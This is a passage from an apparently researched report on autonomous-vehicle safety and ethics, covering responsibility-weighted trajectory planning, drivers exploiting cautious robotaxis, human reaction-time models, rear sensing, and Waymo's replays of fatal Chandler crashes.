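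Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) explain in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that Germany's 2021 law on automated driving adopted the Commission's priority for human life and its ban on weighing people by personal features. The guiding principles they list do not include protecting non-involved parties, and they conclude that the law does not handle unavoidable crashes well.

### A planner that discounts the offender's risk

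Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned ideas like these into software. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and predicts where everyone else will go. For each path, it gives every road user $i$ a risk $R_i$, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass and the angle and place of impact, with values that the researchers fitted to American crash records. The planner sets aside any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no better one exists. It then compares the remaining paths partly by their risk cost:

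$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to the $n$ road users, $J_E$ measures how unequal their risks are, and $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The weights $w$ determine how much each term counts. The last term reduces the cost of endangering people who are responsible for the danger:

$$J_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i < 1$$

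A person with $r_i = 0$ counts fully, and one with $r_i = 0.5$ counts half. Because $r_i$ never reaches 1, the planner never ignores anybody. The published equation for $J_R$ omits the division by $n$, but without it a high $r_i$ would make the planner prefer paths that increase the offender's risk, which the researchers don't intend.

Suppose a speeding car is about to hit the automated car from behind, and the automated car can escape only by swerving towards a cyclist. The risks in the table are invented.

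| | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the automated car | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Speeding driver | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09 |
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Responsibility term, $J_R$, with $r = 0.5$ for the speeding driver | 0.013 | 0 |
| $J_B - J_R$ | 0.027 | 0.030 |

The planner swerves if it uses only the average risk, but with the responsibility term it stays in its lane, which raises the total risk but spares the cyclist. The choice changes when the speeding driver's $r$ rises above 0.375.

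Geisslinger and colleagues would assign responsibility on several grounds. A road user who breaks a traffic rule gets some, as does a driver who hits another vehicle from behind. Everyone in a motor vehicle gets a little because its weight makes the road more dangerous. But they leave the amount for each violation to future research, and in this example that amount determines whom the car endangers.

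The cyclist may be protected even without the responsibility term. The worst possible harm is 0.75 if the car swerves and 0.20 if it stays in its lane. If $J_M$ equals that harm and all the weights are equal, the car stays in its lane even when nobody is responsible. It does so because the cyclist is easy to hurt, regardless of who was speeding. Responsibility matters more when the bystander is in another car and about as well protected as the offender.

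The researchers ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that considered only its own car's risk, it greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists and left the car's own risk about the same. They omitted the responsibility term from these runs because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The results therefore support the planner's protection of vulnerable people but do not test discounting an offender's risk.

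### Why a car that always yields invites pushing in

Geisslinger and colleagues also hoped that the responsibility term would discourage people from counting on automated cars to stop and stepping in front of them. Millard-Ball had analysed this problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. He concluded that pedestrians could behave "with impunity" around cautious automated cars.

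The same reasoning applies to two drivers whose lanes merge. Each can go or yield, as in the game of chicken. The table shows one driver's payoffs, using invented numbers that make a crash ten times as bad as losing one's place.

| | The other yields | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | −10 |
| Yield | 0 | −1 |

If the other driver goes with probability $q$, going is worth $(1-q) - 10q = 1 - 11q$ on average, and yielding is worth $-q$. Going is better only if $q$ is below 0.1. A human driver might be drunk, distracted or stubborn, so yielding is often wise. If the other vehicle is an automated car that always yields, $q$ is zero and going is always better. Nobody crashes, but the automated car loses its place every time. Millard-Ball warned that this disadvantage could slow automated cars in cities enough to hamper their adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked.

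An automated car could restore the deterrent against pushing in by refusing to yield one time in ten, but it would then have to crash into anyone who pushed in on one of those occasions. In *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia* (2019), Jason Thompson and Gemma Read consider a programme of occasional deliberate collisions and find it hard to see how it could be legally or morally acceptable.

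The incentive argument also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. It works only if people can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out, though that is easy with a Waymo that has nobody at the wheel. More importantly, they must be acting deliberately. A driver on the phone isn't weighing payoffs and will not look up sooner because automated cars yield less readily. The argument does apply to people who cut in, take someone else's turn or tailgate to make the car ahead move over.

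### Do drivers take advantage of automated cars?

Some drivers openly say that they take advantage of automated cars' caution. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows it will stop. Robotaxi passengers in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that cautious driving let other vehicles cut them off, and one said that drivers in Wuhan would not necessarily yield.

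Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured the gap drivers leave when they move into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. In 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars, they found 706 such cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Among vehicles at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

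This fits the idea that drivers exploit the Waymo, but there are other explanations. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo may make shorter gaps possible by leaving more room ahead. They also suggest that drivers may have learned that it brakes reliably, which would make a shorter gap less reckless than it looks. Cut-ins at under 5 metres were in fact rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent.

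The researchers treat the higher speed of drivers who cut in as further evidence that these drivers expect the Waymo to give way. But the median driver was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing at that moment. The recordings also come from a dataset that Waymo released in 2021, before most drivers had spent much time around driverless cars.

Experiments and earlier field studies do not settle whether people will exploit polite automated cars. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people passed a simulated automated car more often by the end of the experiment than at the start. But the car was trying to make them slow down, so they were learning to resist pressure more than to exploit politeness. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field research in which drivers merged abruptly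 in front of automated cars, but it also covers a study that attributed drivers' reactions to how much they trusted the technology, and another in which aggressive drivers were the most likely to exploit the cars.

Most of this behaviour delays the automated car very little. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. The consequences are much worse when somebody wants to trap the car. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who blocked and hit a Waymo with three people inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car, which drove away only after the man had stepped far enough back. Hoodline (2026) comments that the car was "working exactly as designed". A rule that protects an attacker from the car can leave its passengers unable to escape.

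Waymo has responded by making its cars less deferential. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. But *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Driving that discourages people from exploiting the cars may therefore also startle pedestrians who were not doing so.

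### When caution itself creates danger

A car that tries to avoid every possible error by others will sometimes brake or stop where nobody expects it. Understanding AI concluded that the mistakes Waymo's cars made in the crashes it reviewed were almost always due to excessive caution. The clearest case is the Waymo that stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The road had no shoulder there, so stopping removed one danger but created another, and two people in the pickup truck complained of back pain as a result. In March 2026, another Waymo stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp in Miami, at the edge of its service area, and stayed there for 45 minutes while several drivers swerved around it.

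Two other crashes may have involved phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a danger that does not exist. In one, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In the other, a Waymo began to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights before the impact. Waymo did not explain why. The reports do not establish that either danger was imaginary, and the drivers behind should have left enough room to stop. But the crashes show that braking "to be safe" can shift risk to the people behind and the car's own passengers.

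A crash involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, is more directly about other people's errors. One of its vehicles braked because a car in the oncoming left-turn lane "accelerated abruptly". Another vehicle then hit the Zoox from behind, and the Zoox's test driver reported an injury. The Zoox had braked in case the oncoming driver was about to make a mistake, and someone else's mistake caused the crash.

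*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how cautiously Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, followed another car in 120 simulated runs. The shortest headway in each run (the gap divided by the following car's speed) was between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5. The researchers classed 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. At 10 m/s, the median headway would leave 85 metres of empty road, enough for several cars to move in.

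Autoware never hit the car in front in those runs, but its caution had little to do with the level of danger. When another car cut in, Autoware's average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the braking needed to avoid a collision ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². The car-following test did not measure how such large gaps affect other traffic, so it is evidence that Autoware is too cautious, but not that its caution causes crashes.

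The rest of the assessment is a problem for the view that automated cars should insist on their right of way. Autoware crashed about a thousand times as often per mile as human drivers, and some of those crashes happened because it did not yield when it had the right of way. In roundabouts, it reacted to aggressive drivers pushing in only once they were in its path. On a test track, a real car running Autoware entered a junction on a green light and collided with a simulated car that had run the red. The real car had braked, but Liu and colleagues judged that a more proactive manoeuvre could have avoided the collision. Autoware is far less capable than Waymo's system, but any car that relies on other drivers to obey the rules will have the same problem.

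### Innocent passengers and hidden excuses

Dangerous drivers often have other people with them. In the example with the cyclist, suppose a child is sitting in the back of the speeding car and faces the same risk as the driver, 0.08. Even if the driver's risk counted for almost nothing, staying in the lane would now carry a total risk of 0.12 to innocent people, against 0.09 for swerving. Swerving would then be the better choice, but the automated car probably cannot see the child. If it treats the speeding car as a single road user, it will discount the child's risk as well as the driver's.

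The driver's own responsibility is hard to judge too. Sensors can detect that a car is speeding, but not whether its driver is showing off, having a seizure or rushing a dying passenger to hospital. Kauppinen accepts that automated cars cannot make such judgments in real time, and treats this as a reason to be cautious about using them where they must interact closely with people. In the original example, without the child, a 30 percent chance that the driver has a full excuse would reduce the expected value of $r$ from 0.5 to 0.35. That is below the point at which the choice changes, so the car would swerve towards the cyclist. Choosing whom to endanger on the basis of such a guess is difficult to defend.

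Neither problem arises when the car can easily escape. Kauppinen's principle concerns accidents in which somebody must bear a risk, and nobody has to if the lane beside the car is empty. Geisslinger's planner would move over with or without the responsibility term, because doing so removes the risk to the passenger and the driver behind without endangering anyone else. The fairness argument therefore does not justify staying put when the car can escape with only a few seconds' delay or a small jolt.

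The defensible part of this view is that the car should not avoid a dangerous driver by putting a cyclist or pedestrian who has no part in the conflict at serious risk. Applying this limit takes much less knowledge than judging the driver, because the car can detect that a cyclist is riding steadily at the side of the road without determining why somebody else is speeding. The limit cannot be absolute, since almost any lane change puts a tiny risk on someone, and most people would accept a slight risk to a driver in the next lane to prevent a probable death.

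The view is also right about who should pay. A court can award money to the injured after hearing whether the driver had a seizure or was using a phone, whereas the car has only seconds to choose whom to endanger. Penalties can also provide some of the deterrence. In the merging game, a driver gains 1 by pushing in front of a car that always yields, so an expected fine worth more than 1 would remove the advantage without a crash. The automated car can take its turn firmly when only its place in the queue is at stake, brake if the other driver goes anyway, and keep the recording as evidence.

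## What human drivers notice and what all-round sensing adds

The practical difference between the human standard and the ability-based one depends on where drivers look, how quickly they react to what they see, and how much sensors facing in every direction can add.

### Where drivers look

People see sharply across only three degrees, according to the Smith System, which at a distance of 50 metres is a patch 2.6 metres wide, enough for one car. Side vision picks up movement around that patch but little detail, so drivers have to keep moving their eyes. *Age-dependent visual exploration during simulated day- and night driving on a motorway* found that drivers in a simulator rested their eyes on one spot for an average of 262 milliseconds if they were younger and driving by day, and 308 if they were older and driving at night. A driver can therefore look at three or four places a second,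 and the mirror is only one of many places to check. On straight stretches, both age groups also used the rear-view mirror less often at night.

Drivers look mostly where they are about to go. *Drivers' Visual Characteristics when Merging onto or Exiting an Urban Expressway* found that drivers joining an expressway directed about 21.5 percent of their glances at the left-hand mirror, which showed the lane they were moving into. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, a case study of one driver on real roads, found that the driver checked mirrors and instruments mainly on straight stretches, where steering takes less attention. A driver waiting at a red light has attention to spare but little reason to look behind, because they are not about to drive that way.

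Other tasks reduce mirror use further. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, drivers who gave voice commands to the car's built-in system looked less at the mirrors and the road ahead, and more at the dashboard. During a demanding memory task, they looked more at the road ahead and less at the mirrors and dashboard.

Mirrors also leave blind spots beside the car, where a vehicle may be about to cut in. Curved mirrors make these blind spots smaller, but drivers tend to think a following car seen in them is farther away than it is. Watching the road behind also distracts drivers from the road ahead. *What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving?* used this as a visual distraction task, testing how well drivers on a real highway kept their lane while they estimated the speed and distance of vehicles coming up behind them.

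The best-known figures for everyday inattention come from the 100-Car Study, which filmed drivers around Washington, D.C. It recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, according to *Assessing the Effects of Driving Inattention on Relative Crash Risk*. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, compared such events with 20,000 six-second stretches of ordinary driving. In 54 percent of these stretches, the driver was doing something unnecessary to driving, such as using a phone. In 44 percent, the driver looked away from the road ahead for a driving reason, such as checking a mirror. Some stretches counted in both categories.

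Glances for a driving reason, such as mirror checks, were associated with 0.45 times the odds of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving, though Klauer and colleagues point out that drivers who check their mirrors are generally alert anyway. Glances away from the road that totaled more than two seconds at least doubled the risk, whatever the driver was looking at. A driver can therefore safely track the traffic behind only in brief glances.

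The 54 percent probably overstates how distracted the average driver is. Klauer and colleagues sampled more ordinary driving from vehicles that had more crashes, near-crashes and minor incidents, and none from vehicles that had no such events. The risk figures also depend on the baseline used for comparison. Klauer and colleagues found that drowsiness multiplied the risk by four to six. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* used a different baseline from the same recordings and found an odds ratio of 38.7 for drowsiness. For complex tasks such as dialling, the ratio was 2.3, whereas the earlier report had found a threefold risk.

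These habits leave a human at the red light with a poor chance of noticing the driver on the phone in time. Suppose the human follows the Smith System's advice and checks the mirror every 5 to 8 seconds. The other driver should start braking about 3.1 seconds before the impact, and the chance that the human checks the mirror during those 3.1 seconds is between 39 and 62 percent. If the human then needs 2 seconds to react and get moving, only a glance in the first 1.1 seconds is early enough, which cuts the chance to between 14 and 22 percent.

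Drivers can also look at a danger without registering it. In a Canadian simulator experiment, a car turned right into the participants' lane without stopping or slowing down. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) report in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that about ten percent of participants hit the car without any visible reaction, and they think distraction may be the reason. That is about three people, since only 26 faced this version of the scene for the first time.

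### Reaction time depends on surprise

An influential scheme from 2000 assigned a fixed reaction time to each kind of event: about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that no fixed number can be right. In experiments where the car ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88 percent of the differences between studies.

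It is also often unclear when to start measuring a driver's reaction time. If a car approaches on a side road and fails to yield, the driver on the main road may have had it in view for ten seconds, with nothing to react to for most of that time.

Engström and colleagues measure a driver's response time from the moment events first contradict what the driver expected. A driver who follows another car towards a red light expects its brake lights to come on, so they require no emergency response. The same lights on an otherwise empty motorway are unexpected. The driver then acts once enough evidence has built up to reach a threshold. A lower threshold makes reactions faster but produces more false alarms.

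They express this as an equation for the accumulated evidence $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,s(t) + \lambda A(t) + \nu(t), \qquad s(t) = -\log P(y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the other car's current position, and $P(y_t)$ is the probability the driver assigned to that position a second ago. An unlikely position makes the surprise $s$ large. The constant $k$ sets how strongly surprise counts, the term with $\lambda$ makes old evidence fade, and $\nu$ is random noise. The driver brakes or swerves when $A$ reaches 1.

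For practical use, they reduced the theory to a straight line. Two people watched each recording and marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it became unmistakable. For a car ahead, the second moment comes when its image grows at 0.05 radians per second, an effect called looming. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time, and the average response time in seconds is

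$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the evidence arrives all at once, but after about 1.6 seconds if it takes 2 seconds to build up.

Engström and colleagues used 36 crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, the largest public collection of everyday driving recordings, which covers more than 3,000 Americans at six sites. In each case, an alert driver with eyes on the road closed in on a vehicle ahead. The researchers then tested the line against the average responses in four earlier simulator experiments.

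| Gap to the car ahead | How hard it braked | Ramp-up time | Observed response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

A fixed 1.25 seconds would be close for the first experiment and far too short for the others. The line is much more accurate, though it misses the slowest case by 0.8 seconds. That experiment had only eight drivers, and its ramp-up time was well outside the range of the original data.

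The line is less accurate for individual drivers. In the 36 recordings, ramp-up time and response time had a correlation of 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30 percent of the variation in drivers' response times. The broader theory has decent support. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that applied models of this type to traffic. In several comparisons, accumulating evidence described response timing better than a fixed delay did. But these models did not consistently outperform other kinds, and most of the publications never tested their model on new data.

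Drivers sometimes see the danger and still wait. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put people in a simulator where an oncoming car steered towards their lane. They began braking and steering only about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car started to drift. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the same pattern as stimulus, wait and response. Waiting is partly sensible because the other driver may correct the drift, and someone who has already swerved could then be in the way.

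The danger at the red light also builds up slowly. Assume that the surprise begins 3.1 seconds before impact and that the driver never looks away from the mirror. A car 1.8 metres wide approaching at 20 m/s reaches the looming threshold when it is 27 metres away, 1.3 seconds before impact. The ramp-up time between those two points is about 1.8 seconds, which gives a predicted response time of about 1.5 seconds. Even this driver would therefore start to act only 1.6 seconds before impact. The formula is based on drivers looking ahead, so it is only a rough guide to how people respond to a car in the mirror.

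### Which human limits a computer can remove

Schumann and colleagues built a simulated driver that reproduces these delays, so researchers can remove human limits one at a time and see what changes. It uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as ways of keeping surprise low. The simulated driver estimates distance and speed from looming, so it misses small changes far away. It predicts several paths for the other car and favours those that obey the rules of the road. When enough surprise builds up, it drops its current plan and searches for a new one. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

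In one run, a car 1.5 seconds ahead braked hard. The simulated driver responded in 1.4 seconds, taking 0.6 to perceive the change, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move its foot.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on conflicts with a braking car ahead and with an oncoming car that drifts across. They then tested it, without further tuning, on the Canadian experiment with the car turning right. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of the human drivers, and it crashed in roughly the same situations. This is good evidence for the model, although every test involved just one other vehicle.

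Removing the human limits had mixed results. When the simulated driver no longer assumed that others would obey the rules, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash at the junction. But in ordinary traffic it became unrealistically cautious, because it had to plan for every movement the other car could physically make. When it no longer built up evidence gradually, it avoided all the crashes with the car that turned without stopping. But it usually crashed when an oncoming car drifted only partly into its lane, because it immediately braked to a halt and could no longer move aside by the time it was clear where the other car was going.

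The oncoming car was most dangerous when it headed straight for the participant at a shallow angle. Most people crashed, and the simulated driver crashed in 82.3 percent of runs. When the simulated driver could consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6 percent. An automated car can compare many more plans than a person can in the same time. The remaining crashes came mainly from uncertainty about where the oncoming car was going, which faster planning does not remove.

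### How Waymo built the NIEON driver

Waymo's NIEON model represents a human driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Its reaction times are based on work by Engström and colleagues, most of it done at Waymo. The company extended their method from conflicts with vehicles ahead to a set of other conflicts, and defined what a driver would expect and find surprising in each. The model uses a single estimated response time for each scene.

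In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe how the model then brakes and swerves. Its braking increases by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes less than 0.3 seconds. When it swerves, its sideways acceleration stays at or below 6.4 m/s². These limits come from what people did in real crashes and near-crashes. The simulation tests braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right.

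Kusano and colleagues credit the model with whichever of the three turns out best, whereas a human has to choose one without knowing the outcome. They also state that nobody drives as well as the NIEON driver, because everybody looks away some of the time, if only to adjust the controls. The data behind the model exclude people who looked away, were drowsy or did not respond at all. The model therefore has ordinary human reflexes, but no human is always attentive and always chooses the best option.

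According to Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Japanese experts set the values for the model driver in UN Regulation No. 157 by having trained drivers perform emergency braking. The model driver starts to brake 1.15 seconds after perceiving a risk, however the conflict develops, and it never swerves. The formula of Engström and colleagues gives the same 1.15 seconds when the evidence takes 1.1 seconds to build up. The comparison is only approximate because the two models measure reaction time from different starting points, but the UN model is broadly slower than real attentive drivers in sudden conflicts and faster in gradual ones.

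Because Waymo designed the NIEON driver and uses it to judge its own cars, the choice of situations to test matters as much as how quickly the modelled driver reacts. In the analysis of the 36 recordings, "eyes on the conflict" meant eyes on the road ahead. Scanlon and colleagues leave out crashes in which the car is hit from behind because they consider evasive action ineffective there. They also start the NIEON driver at the speed and position Waymo's system had when the conflict began, so the model cannot show whether a careful human would have avoided the conflict by driving differently beforehand.

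A driver must already know where a conflict will start to be sure of looking there when it does. The NIEON driver would be looking in the mirror at the red light, then looking ahead a second later if a cyclist fell in front of the car. A human driver can't watch every direction at once, but a ring of sensors can.

### What an automated car detects behind and beside it

Waymo's 2024 description of its sixth-generation system lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all around the car up to 500 metres away. This all-round view leaves no blind spots of the kind that mirrors do. Cameras detect brake lights and turn signals. Lidar detects an object's shape and works in the dark. Radar measures closing speed directly and is least affected by rain and fog.

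Lidars of this type commonly scan about ten times a second, so a car closing at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between scans. The software then needs time to recognise the object and plan a response. In their simulations, Scanlon and colleagues assumed a delay for each part of the software that it exceeds only 5 percent of the time. This is cautious, because the parts are unlikely to all be slow at once. If the system needs half a second in total to establish that a car is approaching and how fast, a car closing at 20 m/s comes 10 metres closer.

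The warning that a car gets from a given range is the range divided by the closing speed:

| Clear view behind | Closing at 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 s | 5 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 100 m | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 3.3 s |
| 200 m | 40 s | 20 s | 10 s | 6.7 s |
| 500 m | 100 s | 50 s | 25 s | 16.7 s |

City streets rarely offer a clear view of 500 metres, because bends, hills, parked lorries and the next car in the queue block it. In the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, a passenger car stood between the Waymo and the speeding SUV. Roof sensors can often see over a low car, but not over a van.

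Weather and dirt shorten the range too. Raindrops scatter laser light and smear camera lenses, and wheels throw up spray that settles on the back of a car. Radar is less affected, but it is worse at separating two vehicles that are close together. Overlapping sensors limit the loss, and makers fit wipers and washers to clean them. A careful person would not set off with snow covering the rear window, and an automated car should likewise check that its rear sensors are clean and allow for the shorter range when they are not.

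Under any standard based on what a driver ought to have noticed, all-round sensing changes the responsibility of the car in front. A human driver can say they were watching the traffic light, but the maker of an automated car with a clear rear view cannot use that excuse, because the car's sensors covered the light and the road behind at the same time.

### Whether the driver behind will brake

A long rear range gives early notice that a car is coming, but much later notice that it will not stop. A car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ must brake at a rate of at least $b = v^2/2d$ to stop in time. Turning this round gives the time left before the impact when the required braking reaches a given rate:

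$$t = \frac{d}{v} = \frac{v}{2b}$$

A driver approaching from behind at 20 m/s who has not braked by 5 seconds away can still stop with gentle braking of 2 m/s². The required braking rises to 4 m/s² at 2.5 seconds and to 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, at 1.7 seconds. Rear sensors with a range of 200 metres instead of 100 detect the driver 5 seconds earlier, but the approach still looks normal during those 5 seconds.

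The formula includes speed but not sensor range. At 30 m/s, the required braking reaches 4 m/s² with 3.75 seconds left. At 10 m/s, it reaches that level with only 1.25 seconds left, although the crash would be much milder. The car can therefore identify the fastest and most dangerous drivers earlier, if its view is long enough.

How sure the car can be depends on how many ordinary drivers brake late. Suppose that one approaching driver in 100,000 will not brake at all, and let $f$ be the share of all the others who have not yet started braking at a given distance. The probability that a driver who is not yet braking will never brake is then

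$$p = \frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.99999\,f}$$

The values of $f$ in the table are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

| Distance | Time left at 20 m/s | Braking required | Others not yet braking, $f$ | Probability of no braking, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5.0 s | 2.0 m/s² | 50% | 0.002% |
| 61.5 m | 3.1 s | 3.3 m/s² | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 0.1% | 1% |
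| 33 m | 1.7 s | 6.0 m/s² | 0.001% | 50% |

The driver on the phone breaks the RSS rule at 61.5 metres. On these numbers, 999 in 1,000 drivers who break it at that point still stop. A car that took evasive action each time would nearly always do so unnecessarily, though sounding the horn might already be worthwhile. By the time the driver is as likely to stop as not, the car has 1.7 seconds left, hardly more than the perfect human watcher had.

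Better prediction can help automated cars identify earlier which drivers are unlikely to brake. Aggressive drivers are easier to identify because their motion is unusual. Engström and colleagues demonstrated this with a prediction system, trained on large amounts of driving data, that assigns a probability to each possible future position of a car. The measured surprise stayed close to zero while a car in the next lane drove normally, and rose as soon as the car began to cut in. A weaving car would keep producing high values. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes running such measurements on board automated cars as well as using them during development.

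Surprising behaviour shows that a driver is unpredictable, but not what they will do next. In Schumann and colleagues' model, once the other car has broken a rule, the simulated driver stops assuming that the other car will obey that rule and predicts a wider range of physically possible paths. This makes the simulated driver readier for a bad outcome but can leave it with no clearly safe option. In the Canadian scene with the car that never slowed down, this uncertainty was one reason the simulated driver often crashed.

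Inattentive drivers are harder to spot, because a car whose driver is reading a message may hold a steady speed in the middle of its lane, just like a car whose driver is about to brake. But inattention tends to be a habit. In the 100-Car data, Klauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how often drivers were inattentive in ordinary driving and how often they had crashes and near-crashes linked to inattention. A driver who drifted across a lane line or braked very late at one junction is more likely to do something similar at the next.

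Suppose that, after such a lapse, the chance that this driver will not brake is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. With the same invented shares, the probability reaches 50 percent at 50 metres instead of 33, which gives the automated car 2.5 seconds instead of 1.7. The automated car gains those 0.8 seconds only if it saw the other car earlier and kept a record of how it was being driven. It will always have had the chance to do this with a tailgater who has been behind it for a minute, but it will have no record of a car that has just turned into the street.

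## What tests and crash records show about crashes started by others

Most of the published evidence on how automated cars perform when someone else starts a crash comes from Waymo. The company relied at first on test driving and simulation, because a small fleet has too few serious crashes for useful statistics. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact Waymo's cars had, however slight, and those that would probably have happened if a test driver had not taken over. For 2019 it lists 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, 18 real and 29 simulated, all with a low risk of injury. The cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, but other drivers' mistakes still led to collisions.

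### Fatal crashes replayed with Waymo's software

Scanlon and colleagues requested the records of all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo now runs a driverless service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that the work was for Waymo. Seventy-two of the crashes had good enough records and involved the kinds of road and vehicle that Waymo's software could handle. The software replaced the initiator in 52 simulations and the responder in 39.

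The software drove as it normally would, so it kept to the speed limit even where the original driver had been speeding. The researchers timed its approach so that the two vehicles would collide unless the software prevented it, and the other vehicle never tried to avoid the collision. They ran each case five times and used the worst result.

As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by obeying the traffic rules and staying in its lane. As the responder, it avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82 percent), made four less severe (10 percent) and left three unchanged (8 percent). In one of the avoided crashes, described in Waymo's *Replaying real life*, a car speeds towards a red light from the side. The simulated Waymo has a green light, but it predicts that the other car will not stop and slows down until that car has passed.

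In the four less severe crashes, another driver turned left across the car's path at the last moment. The software braked but had too little time to avoid a collision. In one crash, the car hit the other vehicle at 29 mph instead of 51, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 29 to 12 percent. In another, the impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the estimated risk from 48 to 37 percent.

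All three unchanged crashes were hits from behind. The car in front was waiting at a red light in one, moving off as the light turned green in another, and driving at a steady speed in the last. Scanlon and colleagues think a driver in this position can do little or nothing, especially when stopped. But their simulations don't test this, because the software did much the same as the original driver and nobody simulated a car that tried to get away. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so they cannot show whether the next lane was free.

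The 82 percent figure is also a poor guide to everyday driving. The study covered only fatal crashes, so just three of the 39 were front-to-rear crashes, which are much more common among less serious crashes. The software avoided some crashes only narrowly, and a small error in the reconstruction could have changed the result.

### How much an attentive human would have avoided

The police had reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so doing better than them is a modest achievement. Scanlon and colleagues therefore ran the same crashes with the NIEON driver, Waymo's model of an always attentive human. They left out three hits from behind as unavoidable, and 20 crashes that the software had avoided without urgent braking or steering, since there was no emergency left for the NIEON driver to respond to. In the remaining 16 conflicts, Waymo's software prevented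 12 crashes and the NIEON driver prevented 10. The 39 responder simulations divide as follows.

| Result | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Waymo's software avoided the crash without urgent braking or steering | 20 |
| Both the software and the NIEON driver avoided it by urgent action | 10 |
| Only the software avoided it | 2 |
| Neither avoided it | 4 |
| Hit from behind, not compared | 3 |

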